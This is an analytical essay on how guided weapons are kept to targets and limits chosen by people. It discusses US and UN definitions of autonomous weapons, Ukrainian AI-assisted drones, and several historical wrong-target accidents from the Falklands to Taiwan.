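# Keeping a weapon's guidance system to the target and limits set by a human

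## What a guidance system does after a person has chosen a target

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb, torpedo or drone that corrects its own course on the way to a target. Its guidance system is the sensors and software that steer it after launch. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, starts its history of American guided weapons with Fido, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of German submarines. It was first used in combat in May 1943. Heat-seeking missiles followed in the 1950s, laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War and satellite-guided ones in the Gulf War of 1991. Since 2023 Russia and Ukraine have been fitting drones with software that tracks a target on camera and flies the drone into it.

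After a person has chosen the target, each of these weapons steers itself, for a period that may last seconds or hours. During that time the target can move, or something similar can drive into view. The stored coordinates can be wrong, or an enemy can tamper with them. Bounding a guidance system means building and loading it so that it can steer towards the chosen target but cannot switch to another, and so that the attack ends if it strays outside limits set by a person. Procurement officials, military lawyers, test engineers and treaty inspectors may have to judge whether such bounds exist and whether they hold.

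### From finding to striking

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "detect-to-engage sequence" or the "kill chain". In an attack on a tank beside a road, somebody first finds it when the camera of an observation drone shows a shape about the size of a vehicle. Somebody then identifies the shape as an enemy tank rather than, for example, a tractor under a tarpaulin. Next, a person selects this tank, rather than the one parked behind it, as the target. After launch, the weapon is steered to the area around the tank and then through its final approach, called terminal guidance, until it strikes.

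Selection is the human decision that everything else here depends on. Software may do much of the work around it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, lets software find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and even time the shot, in what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon. The condition is that an operator keeps control over which individual targets or specific groups of targets the weapon engages. Work puts the difference in terms of order. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and then activates the weapon; with an autonomous one, a person activates the weapon and the weapon then chooses. (How narrowly a person must choose before it counts as selecting an object and not a mere category is a legal question with its own difficulties.)

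A person sometimes chooses the target after launching the weapon. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, a small craft flown using video from its camera, may launch it first and then look through the camera for something to attack, perhaps choosing a target a few seconds before impact.

After a person selects a target, the software can do nearly everything else. According to Work, a modern fire-and-forget weapon travels to the area, detects objects with its own sensors, classifies them, picks out one in its field of view and completes the attack, with nobody watching. Work thinks this is acceptable and that requiring a person to approve every step would be impractical. Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each one searches for an armoured vehicle to hit. Only seconds pass between release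 and impact, so approving every step would require 40 operators, each watching a single submunition.

Some participants in the debate want such a rule, or at least the power to intervene at every step. As Work says, their demand fails for the 40 submunitions. It is stronger for a weapon that flies for an hour, because there is time for a second look, and Work accepts that designers can build in points of human review where these are feasible and useful. Under Work's own principle, the weapon may finish alone within authorised bounds, including bounds of space and time, so anyone who gives up the power to intervene is relying on those bounds instead.

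### Lock-on before and after launch

Lock-on is when the guidance system begins to follow a particular object. It can happen before launch or during flight, and the timing greatly affects what a person can know.

If a weapon locks on before launch, the operator can check whether it has locked onto the intended object and, if it hasn't, not fire. After launch, the software only has to keep following the same object, but it can still fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered into a pile of debris at the last minute.

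If lock-on comes after launch, the weapon leaves with only a target record, which is the data that represent the target, such as coordinates, an image, or a class label like "tank". Its sensor, the seeker, switches on near the expected place and has to find an object that fits the record. In American usage, the region the seeker can take in at that moment is its acquisition basket. The Department of Defense still counts such weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that operators use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the basket holds only the selected targets when the seeker switches on. Whether the weapon strikes the chosen object is therefore a matter of probability, and much of the work of improving the odds falls to the people planning the attack.

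The risk of hitting the wrong ship grows quickly with delay. If the target can travel at speed *v* and the weapon's seeker switches on a time *t* after the last sighting, the target may be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where it was last seen, a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, half an hour's delay gives a circle with a radius of 15 nautical miles and an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large. The seeker could lock onto any other ship in that circle by mistake.

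The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship at an estimated range. If the missile found nothing when it arrived, it flew a radar search over the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. Work classes it as an autonomous weapon, even though the crew had a particular ship in mind. That seems right to me, because a missile that searches a wide enough area is in effect looking for any target rather than the one the crew chose.

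The same thing can happen on land. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

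A drone with a live video link falls somewhere in between. It locks on after launch, but the pilot sees the object on the video and marks it. Anyone judging a weapon should therefore ask whether a person saw the specific object that the software locked onto. Whether the lock came before or after launch is only a rough guide to that.

### Three ways a target can change

Alteration is a change to the stored target or limits after a person has approved them. If somebody changes a taxi booking from 14 Mill Lane to 41, the driver can follow the booking correctly and still stop at the wrong house. In a weapon, the change might come from an intruder, a memory fault or a software update that nobody submitted for approval.

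Reinterpretation can change which objects fit a target description without changing the recorded words. Suppose a customer's booking was for "the white house on the corner", and a neighbour across the street has since painted another corner house white. The booking hasn't changed, but a second house now fits it. A weapon that carries the label "tank" runs the same risk whenever its software accepts a looser match than the person intended.

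Substitution means that the weapon goes for a different object from the one selected. Similarly, a driver following a friend's silver car on the motorway might lose sight of it when a lorry cuts in, then follow a different silver car when the lorry pulls away. Alteration and reinterpretation can both end in substitution, but in this example the plan and the description of the car stayed the same.

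Comparing the stored data with an approved copy can reveal changes to the data, but not a change in how the guidance system interprets it, because the two copies will still match.

### The engagement envelope

A weapon can also hit the right object in the wrong circumstances. For example, the tank by the road might drive into a village and stop outside a school after a person has selected it as the target. That person only considered an attack on an empty road.

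An engagement envelope limits an attack's area, time, target type and number of strikes, and sets the conditions for stopping it. For example, an envelope might allow one strike, only against a tank, inside a given square kilometre and before 14:20, and require the weapon to stop if it loses its lock on the target. A weapon that cannot stay inside its envelope must abort, ending the attack without striking, for example by diverting, disarming or destroying itself. Similarly, weapons under the Department of Defense's directive should finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break it off or get further input from the operator.

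After the Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could travel about 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon's leaders decided against fielding it because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link to an operator could have reduced that risk, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

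### Jamming and the missing pilot

That weakness has made the subject pressing. A jammer fills the radio frequencies between a drone and its pilot with noise, and the pilot loses control, often just short of the target. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most first-person-view drone units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. In November, The Christian Science Monitor reported that jamming was the main reason. The official forecast that AI-operated drones would hit about 80 percent of their targets.

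The remedy for jamming is to let software fly the last stretch. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, but that has since changed. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. By the middle of 2026, Russian jamming could no longer keep up, according to the Singapore institute RSIS (2026).

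A drone can also avoid jamming without software by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The pilot keeps control until the end of the flight, or as far as the cable reaches. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent.

People usually still choose the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots still fly by hand, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the last part of the flight. But the human's part can be very small. Ukraine's defence minister said that a Ukrainian interceptor that shot down a Russian attack drone in 2026 automated 95 percent of the engagement, according to *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). When a person contributes only a click, it matters a lot exactly what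 that click selects. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of "last mile" autonomy. In the first, the weapon always makes the final choice of target, within tight parameters that people set beforehand. In the second, software takes over only if the link fails. The second often gives software a smaller role, but the enemy's jamming then determines when it takes over, which may be before the pilot has marked a target. A designer has to decide in advance what the drone does in that case.

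Jamming also prevents the pilot from calling off the attack. The American directive gives a weapon that cannot keep to its limits two options, stopping or asking the operator, but a drone that has lost its link can only stop. So its limits and whatever enforces them have to be on board when it launches.

### Two claims, two kinds of proof

Those who offer a bounded weapon claim that it strikes only the chosen target and only within set limits. A weapon that never struck anything would satisfy both claims, so neither shows whether the weapon is useful. The Department of Defense addresses this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

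The first claim depends on recognition. The software must tell the selected tank from a lookalike, an object that the weapon's sensors may confuse with it, even through smoke, snow and camouflage. The evidence that it can do this comes from trials, which measure the error rate only under the conditions tested, and the enemy will create others.

The second claim depends largely on measurement. The system checks whether the clock has passed 14:20, whether the weapon is inside the square, and whether it has already struck once. These checks compare a few numbers, and engineers can analyse the logic exhaustively enough to show that no command to strike gets through after the deadline. The numbers still have to be right. Ukraine's defence ministry, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), describes drones that work out their position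 by matching roads and rivers in the camera picture against stored satellite images. On such a drone, even the limit of place depends partly on recognition. The limit of target type always depends on recognition, so it needs the first kind of proof even though it is part of the envelope.

The American directive applies the same standard to both claims, requiring that testing and training "provide sufficient confidence". The 2012 version said "ensure", and Paul Scharre, commenting for the think tank CNAS (2023), called the new wording a softer requirement. The softer wording is accurate for recognition, since no amount of testing can ensure that a seeker will never mistake one tank for another. A buyer can still reasonably require "ensure" for a clock or a strike counter.

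## How guided weapons have come to hit the wrong thing

The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for cases where a weapon hits something its users did not mean to hit. The first version of its directive, in 2012, defined the term to include damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The definition also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

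The 2012 directive also lists causes. Some arise on the weapon's own side: human error, failures in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. Others come from an enemy, through cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor or receiver false signals) and other countermeasures. The list also includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and its wording allows for other causes.

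This is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't help much with writing a specification. "Human error" covers both reading out a wrong number and pressing a wrong button, and different limits prevent them. Sorting accidents by what went wrong is more useful: the weapon locked onto another object, other traffic was in the area, somebody entered the wrong target, or somebody launched the weapon by mistake. The public record is detailed enough to do this for six accidents between 1982 and 2020, although it is thin for the last one, in Iran.

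### Locking onto another object

In May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy jets attacked a British carrier group with French-built Exocet anti-ship missiles and destroyed the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, the board of inquiry's report and correspondence with witnesses.

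The pilots flew low and climbed twice to search with radar. The second time, they saw two large ships behind a smaller one and selected the largest, which was probably the carrier HMS *Hermes*. They fired from just inside 30 miles and turned away. The missiles flew at about ten miles a minute towards where *Hermes* should have been, using inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's position from its own movements. Brooks estimates that their radar seekers switched on about five miles short of that point and began to search for a large echo.

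The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* lay in between, and its crew had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that produces a false radar echo. The missiles probably locked onto the chaff for a moment, flew through it and lost their lock, so the seekers had to search again. This time two large ships were ahead. *Hermes* was bow-on and gave a small echo for its size, while the *Conveyor* was side-on and gave a large one. A lookout on *Hermes* watched a missile approach until "suddenly it bore to the right" and hit the *Conveyor*. Twelve of the people on board died.

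The *Conveyor* was side-on to the missiles because *Hermes* had ordered it onto a heading of 040 degrees. The agreed plan was to show them its stern, on a heading of 130. Brooks suspects somebody garbled the signal, because a turn *of* 40 degrees to port, rather than a turn *to* 040, would have put the ship on the planned heading.

A British defence minister told Parliament that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and had locked onto the *Conveyor*, which was "at the edge of their search area" (Hansard, 1983). Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought that the pilots had probably aimed at *Ambuscade*, the first warship in their path. Whichever ship the pilots selected, the missiles hit a different one, so this was a case of substitution.

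A smaller search area would not have prevented the hit on the *Conveyor*. The missiles flew for about three minutes. A ship at 30 knots can travel 1.5 nautical miles in that time, and *Hermes* was about a mile from the *Conveyor* at impact, so any area large enough to be sure of containing *Hermes* would also have contained the *Conveyor*.

Ending the attack as soon as the seeker lost its lock would have saved the *Conveyor*. But a few rounds of chaff would then have defeated any Exocet, and Argentina had only three air-launched ones left when its pilots fired these two. Argentina also had little reason to regret the result. The *Conveyor* was carrying helicopters and stores for the British landing, and the commander of the British land forces considered its destruction the most serious loss of the war. An attacker has good reason to accept such a limit when ferries or fishing boats are nearby,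 but much less when everything nearby belongs to the enemy's fleet.

On 4 October 2001, during an exercise in Crimea, Ukrainian forces fired an S-200, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at a target drone. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, the missile missed the drone and homed in on an airliner, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, which was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk along an international airway. The missile exploded about 15 metres above the aircraft, killing all 78 people on board. BreakingNews.ie reported that, according to the head of the Russian commission of inquiry, the missile had covered 154 miles in 220 seconds.

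The investigators' final statement identifies the missile and where it came from, but it does not explain why the missile hit the airliner instead of the drone, and the evidence on that point is weaker. Flight International reported the investigators' initial conclusion that the missile had missed the drone and homed on the airliner. The CIA brief *Ukraine* (2001) reported that Russian experts believed the radar had locked onto the wrong target. American officials thought at the time that another missile had already destroyed the drone, which would have left the S-200 without a target. A Kyiv appeals court later ruled that Ukraine's military bore no liability, which is hard to reconcile with the missile fragments that investigators found in the wreckage.

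Ukrainian leaders at first denied that a missile from the exercise had hit the airliner. The defence minister told legislators that the range used in the test was too short to reach it. The head of air defence said that the missile had come down 180 kilometres from the crash. President Kuchma, who had once directed a Soviet missile factory, called an accidental strike impossible. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Leader Agrees Missile Probably Hit Jet* reported that eight days later he accepted that a missile from the exercise was the most probable cause. The officials may well have been right about what the exercise plan allowed, but a planned range limit is only useful if something enforces it after launch, and nothing stopped this missile.

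A self-destruct timer could have stopped the missile before it reached the airliner. At the speed the Russians gave, 0.7 miles a second, a timer set to 100 seconds would have destroyed it after about 70 miles, less than halfway to the airliner. The drone would have had to be closer than 70 miles, which the planners of an exercise can arrange.

### Other traffic in the area

Navies try to clear the area before they test missiles at sea. In December 1988, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile with no explosive in it in the navy's Pacific Missile Range off Hawaii. The target was an old hulk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. The missile instead locked onto the *Jagvivek*, a 550-foot Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and hit its superstructure near the radio room, killing a crewman. The navy said it had fired close enough to the freighter's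 path for the missile to "guide on it instead of the original target" (Los Angeles Times, *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, 1988).

The clearance of the area was the limit that failed. Four days earlier, the navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean with a notice to mariners, and it used radio broadcasts to warn ships away. A spokesman said that crews normally survey the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and that he found it hard to believe they hadn't this time. The navy said the freighter had entered restricted waters. The freighter's captain said that the missile range had given him a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the impact, had told him he was clear. If the captain was right, somebody had drawn the danger area smaller than the area in which the missile could find a ship.

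Both ships were beyond visual range at launch, so the pilot could not have seen the freighter. But a radar search just before launch should have shown it, because it was already close to where the missile would detect it. At 684 miles an hour, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in under six minutes, and a freighter making 15 knots travels about a nautical mile and a half in that time.

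Here, unlike in the Falklands, a tight geographic limit would also have helped. A hulk stays roughly where it is, so a small permitted area around it would have excluded a freighter a few miles away.

Iran's navy lost 19 sailors on 10 May 2020 in what seems to have been a similar accident. The support ship *Konarak* had been putting out targets for an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020) cites state television as saying that the ship had been too close to one of them. According to Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020), the frigate *Jamaran* fired a Noor anti-ship missile, which locked onto the *Konarak* instead of the target.

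The navy first announced that a vessel had crashed and that one person had died. Janes points out that the navy's statements gave no details of the accident. They don't rule out that the frigate's crew aimed at the wrong radar echo, in which case the missile hit what the crew had selected.

Either way, a simple limit was missing. The *Jagvivek* was an unrelated ship passing through, but the *Konarak* belonged to the frigate's own navy and was there to place the target, so the frigate's crew needed only to hold fire until the *Konarak* reported that it had reached a safe distance.

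If a seeker cannot reliably tell a target hulk from a freighter, the people running the test clear the area of other ships instead of relying on the seeker to recognize the hulk. That is reasonable on a test range, but in a war nobody can order all other traffic out of the way, and the same seeker has to work among ships that resemble its target.

### Wrong coordinates

The bomb that struck American troops north of Kandahar on 5 December 2001 hit the coordinates it had been given, but they were the wrong ones. It was a JDAM, a 2,000-pound bomb that steers to a stored position by satellite navigation. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reports a senior defence official's account of how the bomb was given the wrong coordinates.

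An air controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban outpost. He first calculated them in degrees, minutes and seconds for a navy F/A-18. A few minutes later he calculated them again for the crew of an approaching B-52 bomber, who needed them in decimal degrees. He had just recorded the result when the receiver's battery died. When he replaced the battery, the receiver showed its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. He didn't know it did this, so he gave the B-52 crew his own coordinates instead of the outpost's.

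The bomb killed three Americans. The Pentagon first counted five Afghan dead, but the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* later put the number at about 25, citing local officials and military sources. Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day, was in a schoolhouse next door, and flying glass cut his face.

*Defense Department Report, December 5* summarises the Pentagon's first briefing, at which spokesmen said that the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops. The bomb, a JDAM, had landed on the coordinates it received. In HeraldNet's *Deadly accident shows ‘smart bomb’ isn’t perfect*, a spokesman for its manufacturer, Boeing, says that a JDAM is only "as accurate as the coordinates it's given".

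This accident happened because the controller approved the wrong numbers. Everything after that worked, so alteration, reinterpretation and substitution don't explain it. A weapon that follows its instructions perfectly can still kill the wrong people if the record is wrong, and locking the record against changes preserves the mistake.

The crew would not have caught the error by comparing the coordinates in the bomb with the ones the controller sent, because the two matched. An envelope that allowed a strike only within 200 metres of the target would not have helped either, because it would have been centred on the same wrong point.

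A check needs information from another source to catch this kind of error. Comparing the coordinates with the controller's own position would have shown that the two were the same. A limit drawn on the map could also have worked. The Taliban were in ridges across a river from the Americans, so ruling out strikes on the American side would have excluded the coordinates. But somebody would have had to keep that limit up to date, because the village had changed hands more than once in the previous two days.

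The official who spoke to Loeb blamed the accident on poor training and called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations". Better training would help, but everyone nearby would still depend on one man remembering, during a battle, what a receiver does after a battery change. The 2012 directive points to a better remedy. It requires the interface between people and weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give traceable feedback on the system's status. A receiver that replaces the target's position with its user's, without a trained controller noticing, would probably not meet that standard. But the receiver was a separate device, so a buyer who applied the standard only to the bomb would have missed the problem.

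HeraldNet reported that this was the third known JDAM accident in a campaign that had used 3,500 of the bombs. The Pentagon said that the first, in which four Afghans reportedly died, also happened because somebody gave the wrong coordinates.

People can also pick the wrong target. In June 2014, an air strike in eastern Afghanistan killed five American soldiers and an Afghan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the official investigation blamed miscommunication, a controller's mistake about what the B-1B bomber's targeting equipment could do, and "improper target identification". Checking that the coordinates match the intended target location cannot show that the people there are the enemy.

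### Launched by mistake

On the morning of 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese corvette fired a live supersonic missile while the ship was docked at Kaohsiung. The crew were preparing for an exercise in which they would only simulate a launch.

The corvette carried four Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missiles, and only two had the device that lets a crew rehearse a launch without firing. According to the court's findings, published by Liberty Times Net, the petty officer's supervisor asked for four connectors when the test needed two. The weapons officer handed over all four, and the crew plugged in all four missiles. The control system was in combat mode instead of training mode. The supervisor then left the room for five to seven minutes, and the petty officer went through the launch procedure alone and pressed the button.

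The petty officer had entered coordinates for the drill, but nobody had selected a real target. A navy chart in the Taipei Times' *Probe after missile blunder in Strait* (2016) shows the simulated target in the Taiwan Strait, between the harbour and the Penghu islands. The guidance system worked as designed. The missile flew for about two minutes, searched automatically for a target and went through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three others.

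*Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (Central News Agency, 2016) summarises the defence ministry's inquiry, which found that the petty officer had sent the order to fire to two missiles. One stayed on the ship because it had the simulation device. The ministry and the court disagree about some other details, including whether the supervisor had set combat mode himself or had only failed to notice it. But several checks that relied on people had failed by the time the petty officer pressed the button, and a hardware device still stopped one of the two missiles.

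The court sentenced the three men to between 14 months and two years in prison. In *MND explains cause of missile incident*, the reporter Chen quotes the navy's chief of staff as saying that the missile system would also be redesigned to prevent accidental launches. The redesign will probably do more good than the sentences, because none of the three men meant to fire a missile.

A rehearsal in harbour also does not need practice coordinates in waters where people fish. If the coordinates had been in a closed firing range, the mistake would probably have wasted a missile and done no other harm. A limit on target type might have saved the boat too, but only if the seeker could tell a fishing boat from a warship.

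Sometimes there is no time for any limit to work after launch. In 1992, during a NATO exercise, two Sea Sparrow missiles from an American aircraft carrier hit a Turkish ship about three miles away. A Pentagon spokeswoman called it an accidental launching (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A missile crosses three miles in seconds, so the protection has to be on the launcher.

### Matching bounds to causes

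Several of the directive's causes appear in these accidents. Human error and confusing equipment led to the wrong coordinates in Afghanistan and the launch in Taiwan, and chaff, an enemy countermeasure, broke the missiles' lock in the Falklands. None of the six accidents involved a known cyber attack, coding error or sabotaged component. This is only weak evidence that such causes are rare, because four of the six happened in exercises or rehearsals, where no enemy was trying to interfere. People also tend to investigate when a missile hits an airliner or their own troops, but if one hits the wrong truck in a battle, the mistake may go unnoticed.

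In all five accidents with a reasonably clear cause, the target record stayed the same after a person approved it, so a tamper-proof record would not have prevented any of them. Most of the limits that would have helped have few drawbacks. The exception is the limit that would have protected the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which would have caused some of the attacker's missiles to hit nothing.

| What went wrong | Accidents | Bound that would have addressed it |
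|---|---|---|
| The weapon locked onto another object | *Atlantic Conveyor* (1982) | The attack ends when the seeker loses its lock, although this makes chaff more effective |
| | Flight 1812 (2001) | A timer or range limit on board destroys the missile before it leaves the exercise area |
| Other traffic was in the area | *Jagvivek* (1988), *Konarak* (2020) | Nobody fires until a fresh check shows that the area is clear; for a stationary target, a small permitted area around it |
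| A person entered the wrong target | JDAM in Afghanistan (2001) | Somebody compares the coordinates with independent information, such as the position of friendly troops |
| A person launched the weapon by mistake | Hsiung Feng III (2016) | A physical block on every missile during rehearsals, and practice coordinates in a closed area |

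## Deciding whether a person has selected the target

Checking that a weapon stays on its chosen target makes sense only if a person chose that target. A reviewer therefore first asks what a person had selected when the software took over. It may have been one object, a specific group of objects, or only a category, such as "tanks", from which the software then chose.

Groups and categories are easy to confuse because the same words can describe both. Suppose an officer sees four tanks on a drone's video and orders an attack on "the tanks in the field", and a fifth tank drives in before the weapon arrives. The officer chose a category if the order covers the fifth tank, and a group if it covers only the original four. A useful question for a developer is therefore what the weapon would do about a tank that arrives after the order.

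The officer's intention to attack those four tanks is not enough, though, because the weapon acts on its target record. If the record holds only the label "tank" and the edges of the field, the weapon will attack the fifth tank as readily as the four the officer chose.

### The American definitions

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives both definitions in full in their 2012 wording. The 2023 version of the directive changed them little, and Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that it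 did not radically change the original policy.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. A missile that can choose among ships, but that its makers intend only for ships a crew has picked, seems to fit both definitions. The directive resolves this overlap by intention, classing a weapon as semi-autonomous for the purposes of review if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

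The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. According to CSIS, it can circle over a region for up to nine hours, detect radar signals that match its library of enemy radars, and attack the source. The operator chooses the region and the kinds of radar, but nobody chooses the particular radar that the drone hits. That radar may not have been switched on when the drone was launched.

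Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because they count as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics maximise the probability that the missile will find only the selected targets. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a ship they have just seen, but not when they fire it on the basis of an old sighting. The directive's definition also gives no minimum figure for that probability.

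The figure can vary widely. Suppose other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square nautical miles. The chance that an area of *A* square nautical miles contains none of them is then e^(−*A*/100). A seeker that covers 20 square nautical miles has an 82 percent chance of detecting no other ship. For a missile that searches 700 square nautical miles, roughly the area a 30-knot ship could have reached in half an hour, the chance is about one in a thousand. Both crews might have used the best tactics available, so both could say they had maximised the probability. A buyer should ask for the number and the traffic density the developer assumed.

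### What depends on the label

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins, and from three again before fielding. It needs new approval if the developer changes the weapon's algorithms or intended targets enough to take it outside what the officials approved. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this approval process but still goes through testing and a legal review. The Department of Defense also requires a written record of why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, both before development and before fielding. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, mainly supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks.

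The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although even senior officers have thought it does. CSIS quotes an army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who incorrectly said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle".

The definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore still the one to use, though anyone writing it into a contract should first check whether it has been replaced.

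In a letter of 12 June to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision to the directive that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that if an accident could make the United States lose its bases in an allied country, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. The House version of the annual defence bill also tells the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves it to decide most of the details, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

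CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues for a broader definition of "autonomous weapon system" that also covers the software that assigns targets to weapons. If planning software picks a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone, the drone has a single fixed target and looks semi-autonomous, even though no person chose the truck. Strictly speaking, the existing wording already rules out classifying the drone as semi-autonomous, because an operator has to have selected the target. But a reviewer who examines only the drone and its target record would miss that no person chose the truck, because the record looks the same whether a person or software filled it in. The reviewer also needs to know which of them made the entry.

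### Paragraph 25

The other definition comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, as the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a United Nations meeting. Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system.

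The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. Without a person intervening, the combination can identify a target, select it and engage it. Because the description covers combinations, one system could consist of a drone and a separate program that picks its targets, the kind of planning software that worries Bondar and Mande.

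Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and what a weapon was designed for or mainly does is irrelevant. The group had considered proposals to take these into account and did not adopt them. This differs markedly from the American approach, in which the makers' intentions can take a weapon out of the autonomous category.

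The chair then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. Choosing a category from which the system selects objects to engage, or a list of characteristics, does not take a weapon out of the definition, but by implication choosing a specific group does.

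Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record, so individual words may be wrong. But the chair explained the distinction at length and gave an example, so a misheard word would hardly change it.

The word "specific" was a late addition. According to United Nations records, Nigeria supported the chair's proposal to insert it before "group of targets". Without that word, a state could have argued that all the tanks in a valley were a group. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, called the draft definition essential and urged states not to weaken it or narrow its scope (ICRC, 2026).

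The two parts of the chair's explanation are in some tension, because people determine a specific group for a particular attack, while a weapon keeps its capabilities from one attack to the next. For example, a missile may be able to hunt for any warship, but its crew may use it only against a frigate they have identified. The phrase about groups, if it also covers single targets, suggests that this attack falls outside the definition. The emphasis on capability suggests that the missile still falls inside it, and the chair did say that the definition includes any system with the capability. A reviewer who wants to be safe should treat such a missile as autonomous unless the hunting mode is physically absent.

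Falling within paragraph 25 does not make a weapon illegal. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations, that the definition is descriptive and leaves room for later understandings, and that nothing in it requires constant human control in every phase of an attack. Türkiye also opposes using the report as the basis for a treaty. For now, the paragraph settles which weapons the states are discussing, a question they had failed to agree on for more than a decade.

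### A truck, a convoy, a field and some ships

When an operator marks one truck on a video screen and a drone follows it, both definitions treat the selection as a human choice. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a loitering munition, which circles until a good moment to strike, is not autonomous if a person designated its target beforehand. If the drone loses the truck behind a barn and then follows a similar one, it has made a mistake, but it was not designed to select targets itself.

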